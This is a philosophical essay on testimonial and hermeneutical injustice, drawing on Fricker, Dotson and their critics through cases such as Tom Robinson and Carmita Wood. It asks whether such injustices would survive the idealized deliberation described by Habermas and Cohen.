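# Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice in idealized and machine-simulated deliberation

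## What are epistemic injustice and idealized deliberation?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, meaning a person who can find things out, make sense of them and tell others. Jurors who disbelieve a truthful witness because he is Black wrong him in this way. A woman suffers a related wrong when her society has given her no words for what her employer does to her. Idealized deliberation is an imagined discussion in which everyone has an equal voice and nobody can threaten anybody else. In stronger versions, the participants also know all the relevant facts and have as much time as they need. Some political philosophers judge whether a law or decision is legitimate by whether the participants in such a discussion would agree to it.

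The two ideas are connected because deliberation depends on participants understanding and believing what others say. If some participants cannot get a fair hearing for what they know, or cannot express it in terms the others share, the final agreement may result as much from that disadvantage as from anyone's reasons. How far ideal conditions would remove the disadvantage depends on exactly how the terms are defined.

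### Testimonial injustice: the trial of Tom Robinson

In the first chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) takes her main example of testimonial injustice from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial in Alabama in 1935 on a charge of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and that Robinson has not had proper use of his left arm since a boyhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Guards later shoot him dead, by their account as he tried to climb the prison fence.

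On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is guilty, because their picture of Black men as liars shapes how they hear him. Finch seems to know this, since he ends his speech by murmuring, "In the name of God, believe him." When the prosecutor asks Robinson why he did Mayella's chores for nothing, he answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. A Black man's pity for a white woman offends the jurors so much that they lose what little trust they had in him.

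Robinson suffers a credibility deficit, meaning that he receives less credibility than the evidence warrants. Fricker thinks hearers have a duty to match their belief to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. She resists treating credibility as a good to be shared out fairly, like money or health care, because it is not generally in short supply. Prejudice can also inflate credibility, as when a posh accent makes a man sound right, but she does not count any single case of this as testimonial injustice, because it does not insult the speaker as a knower. Critics have challenged this view. *Epistemic Injustice*, an introductory essay by Demirtas, reports Emmalon Davis's argument that a flattering stereotype also wrongs the person it is applied to, by treating her as a specimen of her group.

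A speaker can receive less credibility than he deserves without suffering a testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she is talking to, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. He is in fact a medical ethicist, so when he comments on a technical dispute in ethics, she gives his view less weight than it deserves. Fricker considers this an unlucky mistake, not a testimonial injustice. She says the same even if the mistake came from a hopelessly careless web search, because carelessness is an intellectual fault and the "ethical poison", as she puts it, has to come from prejudice.

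The definition therefore depends on what counts as prejudice. On her view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* sets it out, a prejudicial stereotype is a disparaging association between a group and a trait, and it resists counter-evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment. Solomon, a boy from an isolated village where everybody thinks women are poor at abstract reasoning, is mistaken but not yet culpable. If he goes to university, studies beside able women and still believes it, he is prejudiced. The stereotype need not be a belief, since a sincere feminist may find herself taking female candidates less seriously than male ones. This bears on what "full information" could achieve in an ideal discussion, because resistance to information is part of what makes an attitude a prejudice.

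Fricker also distinguishes systematic from incidental testimonial injustice. Suppose the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic dislike of a certain research method and mark down everyone who uses it. Those researchers suffer a testimonial injustice, possibly a ruinous one, but the prejudice does not follow them into court or the housing market. Racial prejudice, by contrast, follows Robinson everywhere. Fricker calls this a "tracker" prejudice, and she calls the injustice it causes systematic. In her central case, which is systematic, the speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer", meaning prejudice about the speaker's social identity. But an identity prejudice can also be local. Fricker describes a conference where scientists dismissed whatever the few philosophers of science said, which was unfair to them but had little effect on their prospects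 in the rest of life.

Political discussion differs from a courtroom in that most of what people do is not testimony; they propose things, object and ask questions. The concept of epistemic injustice can be extended to cover these acts. Christopher Hookway's example, which Demirtas cites, is a woman's question that the others unjustly dismiss as irrelevant. People can also be silenced without open disbelief, as the American philosopher Kristie Dotson has described.

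### Hermeneutical injustice: the case of Carmita Wood

Robinson has the words he needs, but the jurors will not believe him. Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, arises earlier, when people lack the words and concepts to interpret their experience. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, Fricker (2006) traced this injustice to unequal power, which can prejudice the means by which people understand their social experience.

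Her central example is the real case of Carmita Wood, a Black single mother who took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. According to Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on hermeneutical injustice, a promotion five years later made Wood the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant and brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand in her line of sight and suggestively jiggle his hand in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When she claimed unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She did not know how to describe what had happened and said her reasons were "personal". The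 state refused her claim.

Early in 1975 Wood went for help to Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Baker (2005) describes what happened next in the documentary history *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*. Farley's students had already been telling one another about the men who had pestered them in their summer jobs. When Wood told her story, Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné recalled, they realized that every one of them had had such an experience and that none had ever told anyone. They planned a public meeting, a "speak-out", and needed a name for the problem. Blakemore reports in an article for History.com that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". On 4 May 1975 some 275 women came to the speak-out, and about twenty testified.

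The documents do not agree on everything. Clanchy gives Wood two children and Baker four, which hardly matters here. A more interesting discrepancy concerns the word "personal". In a press release from the campaign, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975), in *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, attributed the word to the state's unemployment service, which had called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". They also wrote that officials had ruled that harassment and its painful physical effects were no good cause for leaving a job. Perhaps Wood said "personal" at the counter and gave details later, so that both accounts are true. But they put the failure in different places. In the familiar version she cannot find the words. In the press release she has evidently got a good deal across, and the officials have no category under which it counts as a reason. (The release was a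 campaign document, and the officials themselves are unlikely to have used a phrase that the campaigners had only just coined.)

Fricker's definition covers both versions. In the formulation she published with Katharine Jenkins in 2017, which Clanchy adopts, a person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she tries and fails to make a significant social experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and hermeneutical marginalization is a significant cause of the failure. The experience is significant if she has an interest in somebody understanding it, as Wood had an interest in the official understanding why she quit. A group is hermeneutically marginalized when its members have a subordinate part, or none, in producing and spreading interpretations of social life. In 1974 women had much less say than men in journalism, law, politics and the universities, so the available interpretations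 of a boss's unwanted touching were mostly men's, such as that he was flirting or that the woman lacked humour. Marginalization makes the harm unfair. A patient who cannot explain her symptoms because nobody has discovered her disease yet may be just as badly off as Wood was, but by this definition her case is bad luck rather than hermeneutical injustice.

Fricker originally said that Wood herself did not understand what was happening to her. Several critics have replied, as Clanchy notes, that a woman with no idea what was wrong would hardly have gone looking for a feminist consciousness-raising group. Wood's words in the press release are clear enough. She says that pinching, leering and "immoral proposals" are as intolerable at work as poor lighting or bad ventilation. But she said this in April 1975, after working with the group, so it is weak evidence of what she understood the year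 before. Fricker's claim has better support from other women. In the transcript of Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), Kate Harps, a secretary whose boss had persecuted her once she stopped dating him, says she had thought there was something wrong with her and the way she was coping. Only on hearing the others did she begin to feel "that it's not me". A former model, whose employer had attacked her when she was about sixteen, kept silent for two years because she believed she must somehow have brought it on. Without the missing concept, these women seem not to have fully understood their own experiences, and neither did their listeners. For Wood, it is safer to say only that she could not make the state of New York understand her experience.

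After the new phrase came into use, Wood (1975) reported in *Woman Alone*, an article for the campaign's newsletter, that some people, including some she had admired and trusted, still thought she had made the whole thing up. She also reported that one prospective employer would not hire anybody involved in such a controversy, though she did find another job, again at Cornell. The article does not prove that the doubters were prejudiced, but her experience shows that a speaker can have the right words and still be disbelieved, so removing one of Fricker's two wrongs need not remove the other.

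Hermeneutical marginalization is a standing condition, whereas hermeneutical injustice is an event that happens only when someone tries to make sense of her experience and fails. Beverley, in *Speak No Evil*, compares the person to salt, marginalization to water, and the injustice to the dissolving. A participant who sits through a whole debate without trying to explain herself may be deeply marginalized and yet, on this definition, suffer no hermeneutical injustice during it.

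The other clarification concerns whose concepts are missing. A community's epistemic resources are the concepts, words, frames and standards with which its members interpret experience and judge claims. Early readers took Fricker to be saying that before 1975 nobody anywhere had the resources to understand harassment, which would wrongly imply that marginalized groups never develop concepts of their own. Beverley recounts that Fricker later explained "collective" resources as the concepts that anyone in a society can use and expect anyone else to understand. The injustice then comes in degrees. At one end, a person cannot explain the experience even to herself. At the other, she and her friends understand it perfectly well, but she has trouble explaining it to an official or a policeman.

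### The ideal conditions

Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, gave the best-known list of conditions for free discussion in his essay "Discourse Ethics" (1983), borrowing the wording from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop a speaker from using these rights. Habermas claimed that people who argue in earnest already presuppose something like these conditions, though he did not believe that real debates satisfy them. His reason was that nobody can sincerely claim to have convinced people by excluding them from the discussion. From there he arrives at the principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in such a discussion.

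Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, turned a similar thought into a theory of democracy in "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989). His ideal procedure has four features. It is free, because participants are bound only by the results of their deliberation and its preconditions, and can act on what they decide. It is reasoned, because they must give reasons for their proposals and only the better argument should persuade anyone. The participants are equal, both formally, since everyone may put items on the agenda, offer reasons and vote, and substantively, since the existing distribution of power and resources does not affect anyone's chance to contribute. The discussion also aims at consensus, based on reasons that persuade everyone committed to this way of deciding. Participants may not find such reasons, in which case they vote. Cohen considers an outcome legitimate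 if and only if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals.

Nobody has actually agreed to anything in such a procedure, so its authority can't come from consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked of a different imaginary contract that a hypothetical contract is not a pale form of a real one but no contract at all. The authority of the ideal agreement comes instead from the conditions under which it is reached. Real agreements often reflect things that have no bearing on whether the terms are good. A tenant signs a bad lease because the alternative is the street, or a committee gives way to its loudest member. The ideal conditions remove these causes, and the thought is that any agreement that remains must rest on reasons each person can accept. If the conditions exclude threats and bribes but not the prejudice that led to Robinson's conviction, the resulting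 agreement will reflect that prejudice while appearing fair.

### How much to idealize

Writers who appeal to what people "would agree on" idealize by very different amounts. The following ordering is neither Habermas's nor Cohen's, but it keeps apart three things that are easy to run together:

- Fair rules: actual people, with the beliefs, prejudices and vocabulary they have now, discuss the matter under rules that give everyone an equal voice and protect everyone from coercion.
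- Full information: the same people discuss under the same fair rules, but they also have every relevant fact and unlimited time.
- Fair concepts: on top of all that, the concepts they think with come from a history in which every group had an equal part in shaping them.

Under fair rules, Wood and the officials deciding her claim for benefits in 1974 would talk as equals and nobody could punish her for speaking, but they would still use the language of 1974. With full information, the officials would also learn how many other women had left jobs for the same reason, and the discussion could go on indefinitely. Habermas makes a related point elsewhere, that participants must suppose they could reach a rational agreement if the argument were open enough and went on long enough. Wood and the officials might or might not invent the missing concept. Under fair concepts they wouldn't need to,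 because a society in which women had always had an equal say would presumably have named what happened to Wood generations earlier.

The last step is far bigger than the others. Habermas's rules, taken as written, require little more than the first level. Cohen's substantive equality goes further, and he also worries about preferences that people have fitted to their own subordination, but he describes equality of power and resources, not of concepts. The last step also raises a problem of its own. People who had grown up with a different history and different concepts would not be the people of Ithaca in 1974, so it is less clear why their agreement should bind anyone who actually lived there.

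### The standard and an estimate of it

Nobody can observe the result of an idealized deliberation, whatever the level of idealization. Suppose a town council wonders whether residents would agree, after a fair and informed discussion, to scrap the night bus. The standard is what they would agree on. The mayor's hunch, the verdict of thirty residents chosen by lot, and the output of a language model instructed to simulate the debate are all estimates of it. If the mayor has never listened to the cleaners who ride that bus home and predicts that everyone would agree, his estimate is bad, but the standard is unaffected. If the residents in the ideal discussion would themselves dismiss the cleaners, the fault would lie in the standard, and even a perfect estimate would reproduce the injustice.

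Habermas did not think an estimate could replace a discussion. In the same 1983 essay, he insists that people must actually argue about norms with one another, rather than have one mind run through the argument on everyone's behalf. On that view, the mayor's hunch would lack something even if it were right.

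## How can people be silenced without being openly disbelieved?

The jurors who convicted Tom Robinson heard his testimony before they rejected it, but many speakers do not get that far. Kristie Dotson (2011) describes what happens to them in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, starting from the fact that speakers depend on their hearers. A woman can choose her words carefully and say them loudly enough, but she cannot make her hearers grasp what she means or treat her as someone who might know.

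Dotson calls it epistemic violence when hearers fail a speaker in this way because of a harmful kind of ignorance. The phrase comes from the theorist Gayatri Spivak, who used it for the silencing of groups such as illiterate peasants and the poorest city workers. Dotson's use of it includes failures that hearers don't intend or even notice.

The ignorance has to be reliable, meaning it follows from a predictable gap in what someone knows or is able to understand. Dotson's example is a three-year-old, who can be counted on to know nothing about how people vote in Michigan. Reliable ignorance is often harmless, but it becomes pernicious when it harms somebody in a particular context. A bus passenger who knows nothing about domestic violence probably harms no one by it, whereas a doctor with the same gap may send a patient home to be beaten again. To judge whether someone's ignorance is pernicious,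 one therefore also has to know who depends on that person and who has power over whom.

Dotson's test differs from Fricker's. For Fricker, the careless ethicist who mistook a colleague for a doctor committed no testimonial injustice, because she had no prejudice. Dotson's test doesn't depend on the hearer's motives or even on blame, and she accepts that a child can commit epistemic violence. She is more interested in practices of silencing than in single episodes. Anyone may misunderstand a speaker once, but a hearer whose ignorance is reliable will fail the next speaker in the same way. A drawback of this definition is that calling something epistemic violence doesn't settle whose fault it was.

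### Testimonial quieting

Dotson describes two practices of silencing. Testimonial quieting happens when an audience fails to recognize a speaker as a knower. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, identifies stereotypes as among the main causes, such as the notion that women are unreliable on subjects that call for rigour and calm judgement. Rogers (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, mentions the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's account of four "controlling images", stereotypes of Black women that affect whether Americans regard them as competent sources of knowledge.

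Quieting is hard to separate from Fricker's testimonial injustice. Warman describes a quieted speaker's testimony as undervalued or completely ignored, and Robinson's jurors undervalued his. But the clearest cases of each differ in how listeners respond. The prosecutor cross-examines Robinson, whose answers matter enough to anger the jury. When a speaker is fully quieted, the others carry on as if she had said nothing, so she has no rejection to contest.

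### Testimonial smothering

Testimonial smothering is harder to notice because the speaker does it herself. She limits her testimony to what her audience has shown it can handle. The audience's shortcomings coerce her into this, which distinguishes smothering from holding something back for innocent reasons, such as sparing someone's feelings or getting out of a dull conversation.

Dotson thinks testimonial smothering typically occurs when three conditions hold. First, the testimony is unsafe and risky, meaning that the audience could easily misunderstand it, which could produce false beliefs that do social, political or material harm. Second, the audience has shown the speaker that it is incompetent with testimony of this kind. Third, this incompetence comes, or appears to come, from pernicious ignorance. Competence here does not require expertise, but it does require hearers to notice when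 they don't understand, because the danger comes from misunderstandings they don't notice. A layman at a lecture on theoretical physics is competent in Dotson's sense if he follows some of it and realizes when he is lost.

One of her examples, which draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, concerns domestic violence among African Americans. A Black woman who talks publicly about her husband's abuse risks listeners taking it as evidence about Black men in general. Some African Americans have therefore regarded testimony about domestic violence and rape as damaging to their communities, and the resulting silence has often harmed the victims.

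The listeners in this example may believe everything the woman says and still draw a false conclusion about millions of other people. Even if they gave her exactly the credibility that the evidence warrants, as Fricker asks of hearers, she would still have the same reason to keep quiet. Warman's summary, that smothering "occurs as a result of anticipated quieting", seems too narrow, because this woman anticipates that people will believe her and misuse what they have learned.

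Warman applies the idea of smothering to patients who don't tell their doctors about domestic violence. Several studies cited in the paper found that most such women would not volunteer the information to a physician, but that many would prefer to be asked. Other studies found that many who did speak were disbelieved, blamed and criticized. The wish to be asked suggests that these women have something to say and are waiting for a sign that the doctor can deal with it. It doesn't prove smothering, since shame or fear of the partner might also keep a woman silent until somebody asks.

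The same cases show a weakness in Dotson's second circumstance. A patient whose last two doctors blamed her has good reason to expect the same from a third, even if the new doctor has not demonstrated any incompetence. Warman argues that her silence should count as smothering unless the new doctor gives her some sign of competence. Dotson sensibly included the condition to exclude speakers whose distrust of the audience is unreasonable. Requiring a reasonable expectation of incompetence would also exclude them, while including the patient. But an outsider would then have to judge what she could reasonably expect, with less evidence than if the doctor had said something crass.

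Other writers have described the same silences differently. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, classify smothering as a kind of paternalism because the speaker interferes with her audience's inquiry for the audience's benefit and without consulting it. This does not fit Crenshaw's case well, since the people who most need protection there are the speaker and her community. McWilliams (2024), in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*, argues that injustice can come from the way a dominant audience reacts to testimony, as well as from failures to hear, understand or believe it. Carmita Wood experienced something similar when an employer, who may have understood her perfectly, refused to hire anyone involved in her controversy.

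### When the concepts exist and others will not learn them

A woman who smothers her testimony often knows exactly what she would say. This matters for hermeneutical injustice because Fricker's main example was a woman who supposedly lacked the words. In the early 2010s the philosophers Rebecca Mason and Gaile Pohlhaus objected, as Rogers reports, that Fricker focused too much on people who fail to understand their own experience and neglected the ways of understanding that marginalized communities already have. Dotson (2012) agreed in "A Cautionary Tale" that a society always contains more than one set of concepts for interpreting experience.

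Rogers illustrates the objection with a story from the legal scholar Patricia Williams. One Saturday afternoon in 1986, Williams, who is Black, pressed the buzzer at the door of a store where white customers were shopping. A white teenager looked at her and mouthed, "We're closed." Williams understood at once what had happened and what such buzzers were for. But when she described the incident for a law review, in connection with a symposium on excluded voices, the editors removed every reference to her race. They said it was against editorial policy to describe people's physiognomy. Without her race the story makes no sense, because the shop assistant is rude to a customer for no reason. Williams had the concepts she needed to explain the incident, but the editors' rule about what was relevant prevented her from using them in print.

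Pohlhaus explained how such a situation can last. Dotson (2018), in *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique*, the French translation of a 2014 paper, sets out the two ideas behind the explanation. The first is that a person's position in society affects what she has reason to notice. The second is that knowledge also requires language, concepts, methods and standards, which people can only build together. Members of a marginalized group may develop concepts for what they notice, but other people, who seldom have to deal with those parts of the world, can manage very well without those concepts.

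Rogers points out that a Black woman shopping for a skin-coloured bra soon learns that "nude" means the colour of white skin. She has to learn the dominant vocabulary to get what she wants and, in more serious situations, sometimes to stay alive. White shoppers do not need to learn hers, and they may have an interest in not learning it if it would make their advantages look bad. Pohlhaus calls their refusal willful hermeneutical ignorance. They keep using inadequate concepts to understand the world even though they could learn better ones developed by people who have had the experience.

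Dotson calls the resulting harm contributory injustice. It occurs when someone's willful hermeneutical ignorance, maintained by prejudiced concepts, prevents another person from contributing to the community's shared concepts.

On this account, the kind of injustice in the Wood case changes over time. In 1974 a concept seems to have been missing. By the spring of 1975 the women in Ithaca had one and were explaining it to anyone who would listen. An official who heard the explanation and kept filing such complaints under "personal" would have committed a contributory injustice. If Wood herself used that word at the counter, that might also have been smothering, because she may have had more to say and judged that the official would not understand it. The surviving accounts don't settle the matter.

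Fricker has replied to her critics that hermeneutical injustice always came in degrees. According to *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (Catala, 2024), Fricker's example at the mild end is the man in the novel *Enduring Love* who cannot get the police to understand that a religious fanatic is stalking him. Fricker places her critics' examples between his case and Wood's and calls them "midway cases". Catala therefore suggests that contributory injustice could be one kind of hermeneutical injustice, broadly understood. This classification seems fair, but the cases still differ in practice, because women without a concept need the chance to work one out together, as they did at Cornell, whereas Williams needed her editors to change their minds.

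### Three orders of exclusion

Dotson (2014) sorts these wrongs by how much would have to change to correct them. Her general term is epistemic oppression, which she defines as persistent exclusion that hinders a person from contributing to knowledge production. She borrows the sorting from the organizational theorists Jean Bartunek and Michael Moch, who distinguished three degrees of change in a firm. Staff can apply their existing ideas better, replace some of them, or learn to see that they have a framework of ideas and might need a different one.

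Dotson explains the matching kinds of exclusion by adapting Plato's story of prisoners who have been chained in a cave since childhood, facing a wall, and know the world only through the shadows that passers-by cast on it. Suppose the prisoners sit in a row and have come to look down on those at the left end. When a prisoner on the left reports what she has seen, the others assume she is lying or confused. This is first-order exclusion, and testimonial injustice is its standard case. The prisoners already share the idea that a credible witness deserves belief, but they apply it badly. Dotson thinks they must at least apply it properly, which takes reform rather than revolution. This is still hard, because those on the right have more credibility than they deserve and would have to give some up, and because the people best placed to correct the prejudice are the ones nobody believes.

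Now suppose that some shadows are visible only from the left end. The common language grew up among the prisoners in the middle and on the right, so it has no word for these shadows. The prisoners on the left may have invented their own word, but the rest do not know it. This is second-order exclusion, the kind that includes hermeneutical injustice. Fixing it requires changing the language, not just using it better. This is difficult mainly because the language works well for most of the people who use it, so they notice nothing wrong. Dotson quotes María Lugones, who wrote that white feminists could ignore women of colour in the same room because their world was complete without them.

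For the third order, Dotson adds that people walk through the cave to feed the prisoners, always coming from the right. Everyone has heard voices on both sides except the prisoner at the far left, who has never heard one on her left. This leads her to suspect that the cave is bigger than anyone thinks. The common language already has the words she needs to say so clearly. But accepting her report would upset so many of the others' beliefs that they find it easier to call her mad or a liar, or to laugh at her.

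She fails because of resilience, Dotson's term, taken from ecology, for the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it has to change its structure. The system here is everything that makes knowledge possible in a community, including its concepts, habits of attention and picture of what the world could be like. Dotson does not think resilience is bad in itself. People whose whole outlook collapsed at every surprise could never learn anything, because they would have no stable background against which to notice a change. But the stability that lets people learn also lets them dismiss the prisoner on the left.

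Dotson calls the first two orders reducible to social and political power, and the third irreducible, because the main obstacle differs. In the first two, some groups have more power than others over what counts as knowledge, and they acquired it through an ordinary social and political history. In the third, the main obstacle is the difficulty of seeing that anything is wrong. People have to use their own system of thought to examine it, so they may notice only what that system lets them notice, and can come away reassured. Someone with enormous political power would face the same difficulty.

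Dotson considers two objections. The first is that enough social and political power might overcome third-order oppression. She says she can grant this, because a powerful reformer would still find third-order oppression difficult to change for a different reason from the other two orders. The second is that resilience might be what makes all three orders hard to change. Dotson is unsure whether this is an objection or only a change of terms, and she would accept it as long as the three remain distinct.

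Dotson's paper does not show that third-order exclusion exists. She says her aim is to work out the concept, so she is content with an allegory. Catala reports that Dotson's 2012 paper matched the third order with contributory injustice. The match is imperfect, because Williams's editors only had to drop a rule, while the prisoners have to reconsider what sort of place they live in. Pohlhaus goes further in a 2020 sentence quoted in Concept Cartography's *third order epistemic exclusion*, writing that when a whole system is unfit to serve certain knowers, developing it further is not enough and they need a new one.

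### Rogers against the division

Rogers thinks all three orders are irreducible. Like Fricker, Rogers counts a concept as shared only if people can use it and expect everyone else to understand. Since powerful people largely decide what others will accept, the shared concepts are the dominant ones. The phrase "sexual harassment" came from outside the shared concepts, and the women who coined it had to question those concepts to do so. Williams's editors, too, had to question their own idea of relevance. Even testimonial injustice draws on shared concepts, because they include the stereotypes that lower a speaker's credibility, such as the belief that Black people are paranoid about racism. Rogers concludes that people must use outside ideas to challenge the shared concepts in all three orders, whereas Dotson thought this was necessary only in the third.

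Rogers also thinks the division could mislead reformers into believing that a transfer of power would be enough. Rogers's example is Barack Obama's presidency, which many white Americans took as proof that racism was over, so they could dismiss a complaint of discrimination by pointing to the Black president. A critic might say that one man's election was hardly a real transfer of power. Rogers answers that as long as people's ideas about race stay the same, they will keep mistaking apparent transfers for real ones, so redistribution may be necessary but can never be sufficient.

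This shows that all three cases require some questioning of shared ideas. Dotson's claim, however, was about the main obstacle in each case, and Rogers's best example suggests that the need for such questioning is not always the main one. Williams eventually persuaded her editors that race was central to the story. However reluctant they were, they could follow her argument, roughly as Dotson would expect in a second-order case. Rogers's argument is stronger for testimonial injustice. Atticus Finch appeals only to standards that the jurors already profess, such as judging a man on the evidence, and he loses. Dotson could attribute his defeat to the jurors' interest in keeping their standing over Black people. But if the stereotype affects what they can recognize as evidence, asking them to apply their standards properly will not be enough. Rogers concedes that the three wrongs call for different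 skills, so the disagreement is mainly about whether Dotson's labels would lead a reformer to overlook part of the work.

### Injustice without oppression

Catala asks whether we still need the concept of epistemic injustice if we have the concept of epistemic oppression. Fricker and Dotson broadly agree that systematic epistemic injustice is a form of oppression, but this leaves out incidental injustice, such as journal referees' prejudice against a research method. Catala imagines a Spanish scholar whose English-speaking colleagues discount his work because of his language, though everyone in Spain takes him seriously. She also imagines a middle-class white man whom a hiring committee rejects, despite his important dissertation, because his degree is not from an Ivy League university. Both men suffer an injustice that could end their careers, but calling them oppressed would weaken the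 meaning of the word.

Catala gives a further reason to watch for local prejudices: they sometimes stand in for wider ones. A committee that favours famous universities may sincerely say that it cares only about quality, yet research she cites has found that using prestige in this way keeps out women, non-white candidates and people from poorer families. Someone looking only for open racism or sexism would miss this. Catala also describes an administrator who turns down a cleaner's reasonable request but immediately grants the same request when a professor makes it. Whether the cleaner is treated this way elsewhere makes no difference to the administrator's decision.

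## Would unfair distrust of speakers survive ideal conditions?

In Cohen's ideal procedure, only the better argument should persuade anyone. A juror who discounts Tom Robinson's word because Robinson is Black is responding to something other than an argument. If participants weigh every contribution on its merits, none of them can commit a testimonial injustice, so on this view the ideal rules out prejudice by definition, just as it does threats and bribes.

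The argument is valid, but it assumes a lot. Habermas's rules, and most of Cohen's, concern what people may do, such as speak, ask questions and add items to the agenda. A chairman can enforce rules like that but can't make people weigh what they hear on its merits, because that happens in their heads.

Fair rules alone therefore don't end testimonial injustice, because they leave people's prejudices as they are. Robinson testified and had a capable lawyer. Protection from threats would have made him much safer, but the jurors would still have thought of Black men as liars. A sincere promise of impartiality would not be enough either. Fricker's feminist, who takes female candidates less seriously than male ones, would make the promise in good faith and break it without noticing.

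The promise does affect what hearers owe, though. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, imagines a woman, Zara, who skips an online article because its author supports the Tea Party, an American right-wing movement. She may be underrating him, but she has more news than she can read, and Maitra thinks she does him no injustice. Jurors, however, have promised to give each witness the credibility the evidence demands. People who deliberate about decisions that will bind one another have presumably promised the same, so they can't use Zara's excuse.

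### Hiding who is speaking

If hearers misuse their knowledge of who is speaking, one remedy is to circulate contributions without names. This works well for some contributions. *A Tale of Two Injustices* (Davis 2021) describes Lina, an undergraduate woman of colour, who keeps telling her discussion group to look at page forty-five of the assigned text. The others ignore or dismiss her. About ten minutes later, another student announces that he has found something important on that page, and they all turn to it. If Lina's suggestion had arrived unsigned, the group could have looked at the page and judged for themselves. Arguments are similar, since anyone can check the steps without knowing who wrote them.

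A report of experience is harder to separate from its author. When a woman says that her supervisor touched her while they were alone, the others usually have little to check, so whether they believe her depends partly on whether they trust her. Without her name they can't apply their prejudices about her, but they also lose their reasons for trusting her. They don't know whether she worked there, or whether ten similar reports come from ten women or from one. The report may also reveal what removing her name was meant to hide, for example if she mentions being the only woman in the laboratory.

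Even perfectly concealing who is speaking would not remove prejudice about what they say. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, points out that belief in testimony depends both on how reliable the speaker seems and on how plausible the claim would be whoever made it. Prejudice can distort either. Lowe imagines a juror at Robinson's trial who has lost all prejudice about Black people's honesty but keeps the rest of his white supremacist worldview. This juror hears that a Black man did a white woman's chores out of kindness, that she kissed him and that he resisted. He rejects the story because he thinks Black men don't behave like that, so an unsigned transcript would probably not have saved Robinson. Mayella seems to understand what the jury will find plausible, since she claims to have offered Robinson a nickel for the work.

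Davis gives a case in which the speaker's identity plays no part. A doctor called Preston starts telling colleagues what he has learned about fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and another doctor cuts him off because "those patients are just looking for attention" and it only affects women. Davis counts this as testimonial injustice based on content. *Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice* (Dembroff and Whitcomb 2019) describes similar cases but, as Lowe notes, puts them in the broader category of epistemic injustice. The classification matters to the argument from definition because an ideal that excludes only testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense would still allow Preston's colleague to interrupt him.

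### A rational hearer with misleading evidence

Participants who have no prejudice of either kind in Fricker's sense, who hold nothing against anybody and never resist evidence, might still underrate some speakers. This could happen if Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, is right about Solomon, the village boy who thinks women are poor at abstract reasoning.

Fricker counts Solomon as prejudiced if university doesn't change his mind about women's ability to reason. Begby replies that one able woman would refute the belief that every woman is worse at reasoning than every man, but hardly anyone believes that. Solomon already knows that ability varies, since he considers his cousin Ron as dim as most women. He believes that women are less able on average, with exceptions. Universities select for ability, so he would expect to meet exceptions there, and he can give each woman in his classes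 full credit for her intelligence without revising his belief.

Begby also thinks Solomon formed the belief reasonably, because what everyone around a child tells him is evidence, even when it is false. In *Prejudiced Belief*, he compares such beliefs to outdated scientific theories, which scientists may have been justified in holding given their evidence.

Silva (2018), in *A Bayesian explanation of the irrationality of sexist and racist beliefs*, accepts the point about the university but notes that Solomon also meets people elsewhere, such as on the bus. Suppose Solomon starts out 95% confident that a randomly encountered intelligent person is more likely to be a man, and 5% confident that either sex is equally likely. Around town, half the intelligent people he meets turn out to be women. His confidence in the first view should drop to about 49% after 42 such people and below 10% after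 152. How fast it drops depends on his initial confidence, but unless he starts out certain, he should eventually give up the belief.

This correction needs a fair sample, and Solomon must also be able to recognize a counterexample. That is easy when he overhears a brilliant telephone conversation but harder with testimony. To discover that a group of witnesses is reliable, a hearer has to learn whether their reports were true without taking their word for it. If nobody checks, he may learn nothing about their reliability, even over a long acquaintance.

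In *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, a hostile review of the book in which Begby later developed his argument, Madva (2022) objects that Begby's examples feature intellectually virtuous young men whom circumstances have cut off from nearly all contrary evidence. Madva says that such people of course look rational, but that Begby makes no effort to show how common they are. This is a fair objection to a book on prejudice in the real world. It is weaker here, because the claim that rational hearers cannot underrate a group covers every possible case, so one possible exception refutes it.

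Maitra's cases help to show which prejudices good reasoning would correct. In one, David thinks Black people are lazy because many of the Black residents of his building are out of work. He could easily meet other Black neighbours who would change his mind, but he avoids them because he dislikes Black people. Maitra considers him prejudiced even though he doesn't resist any evidence he receives. Deliberators with full information and no dislikes would not make his mistake.

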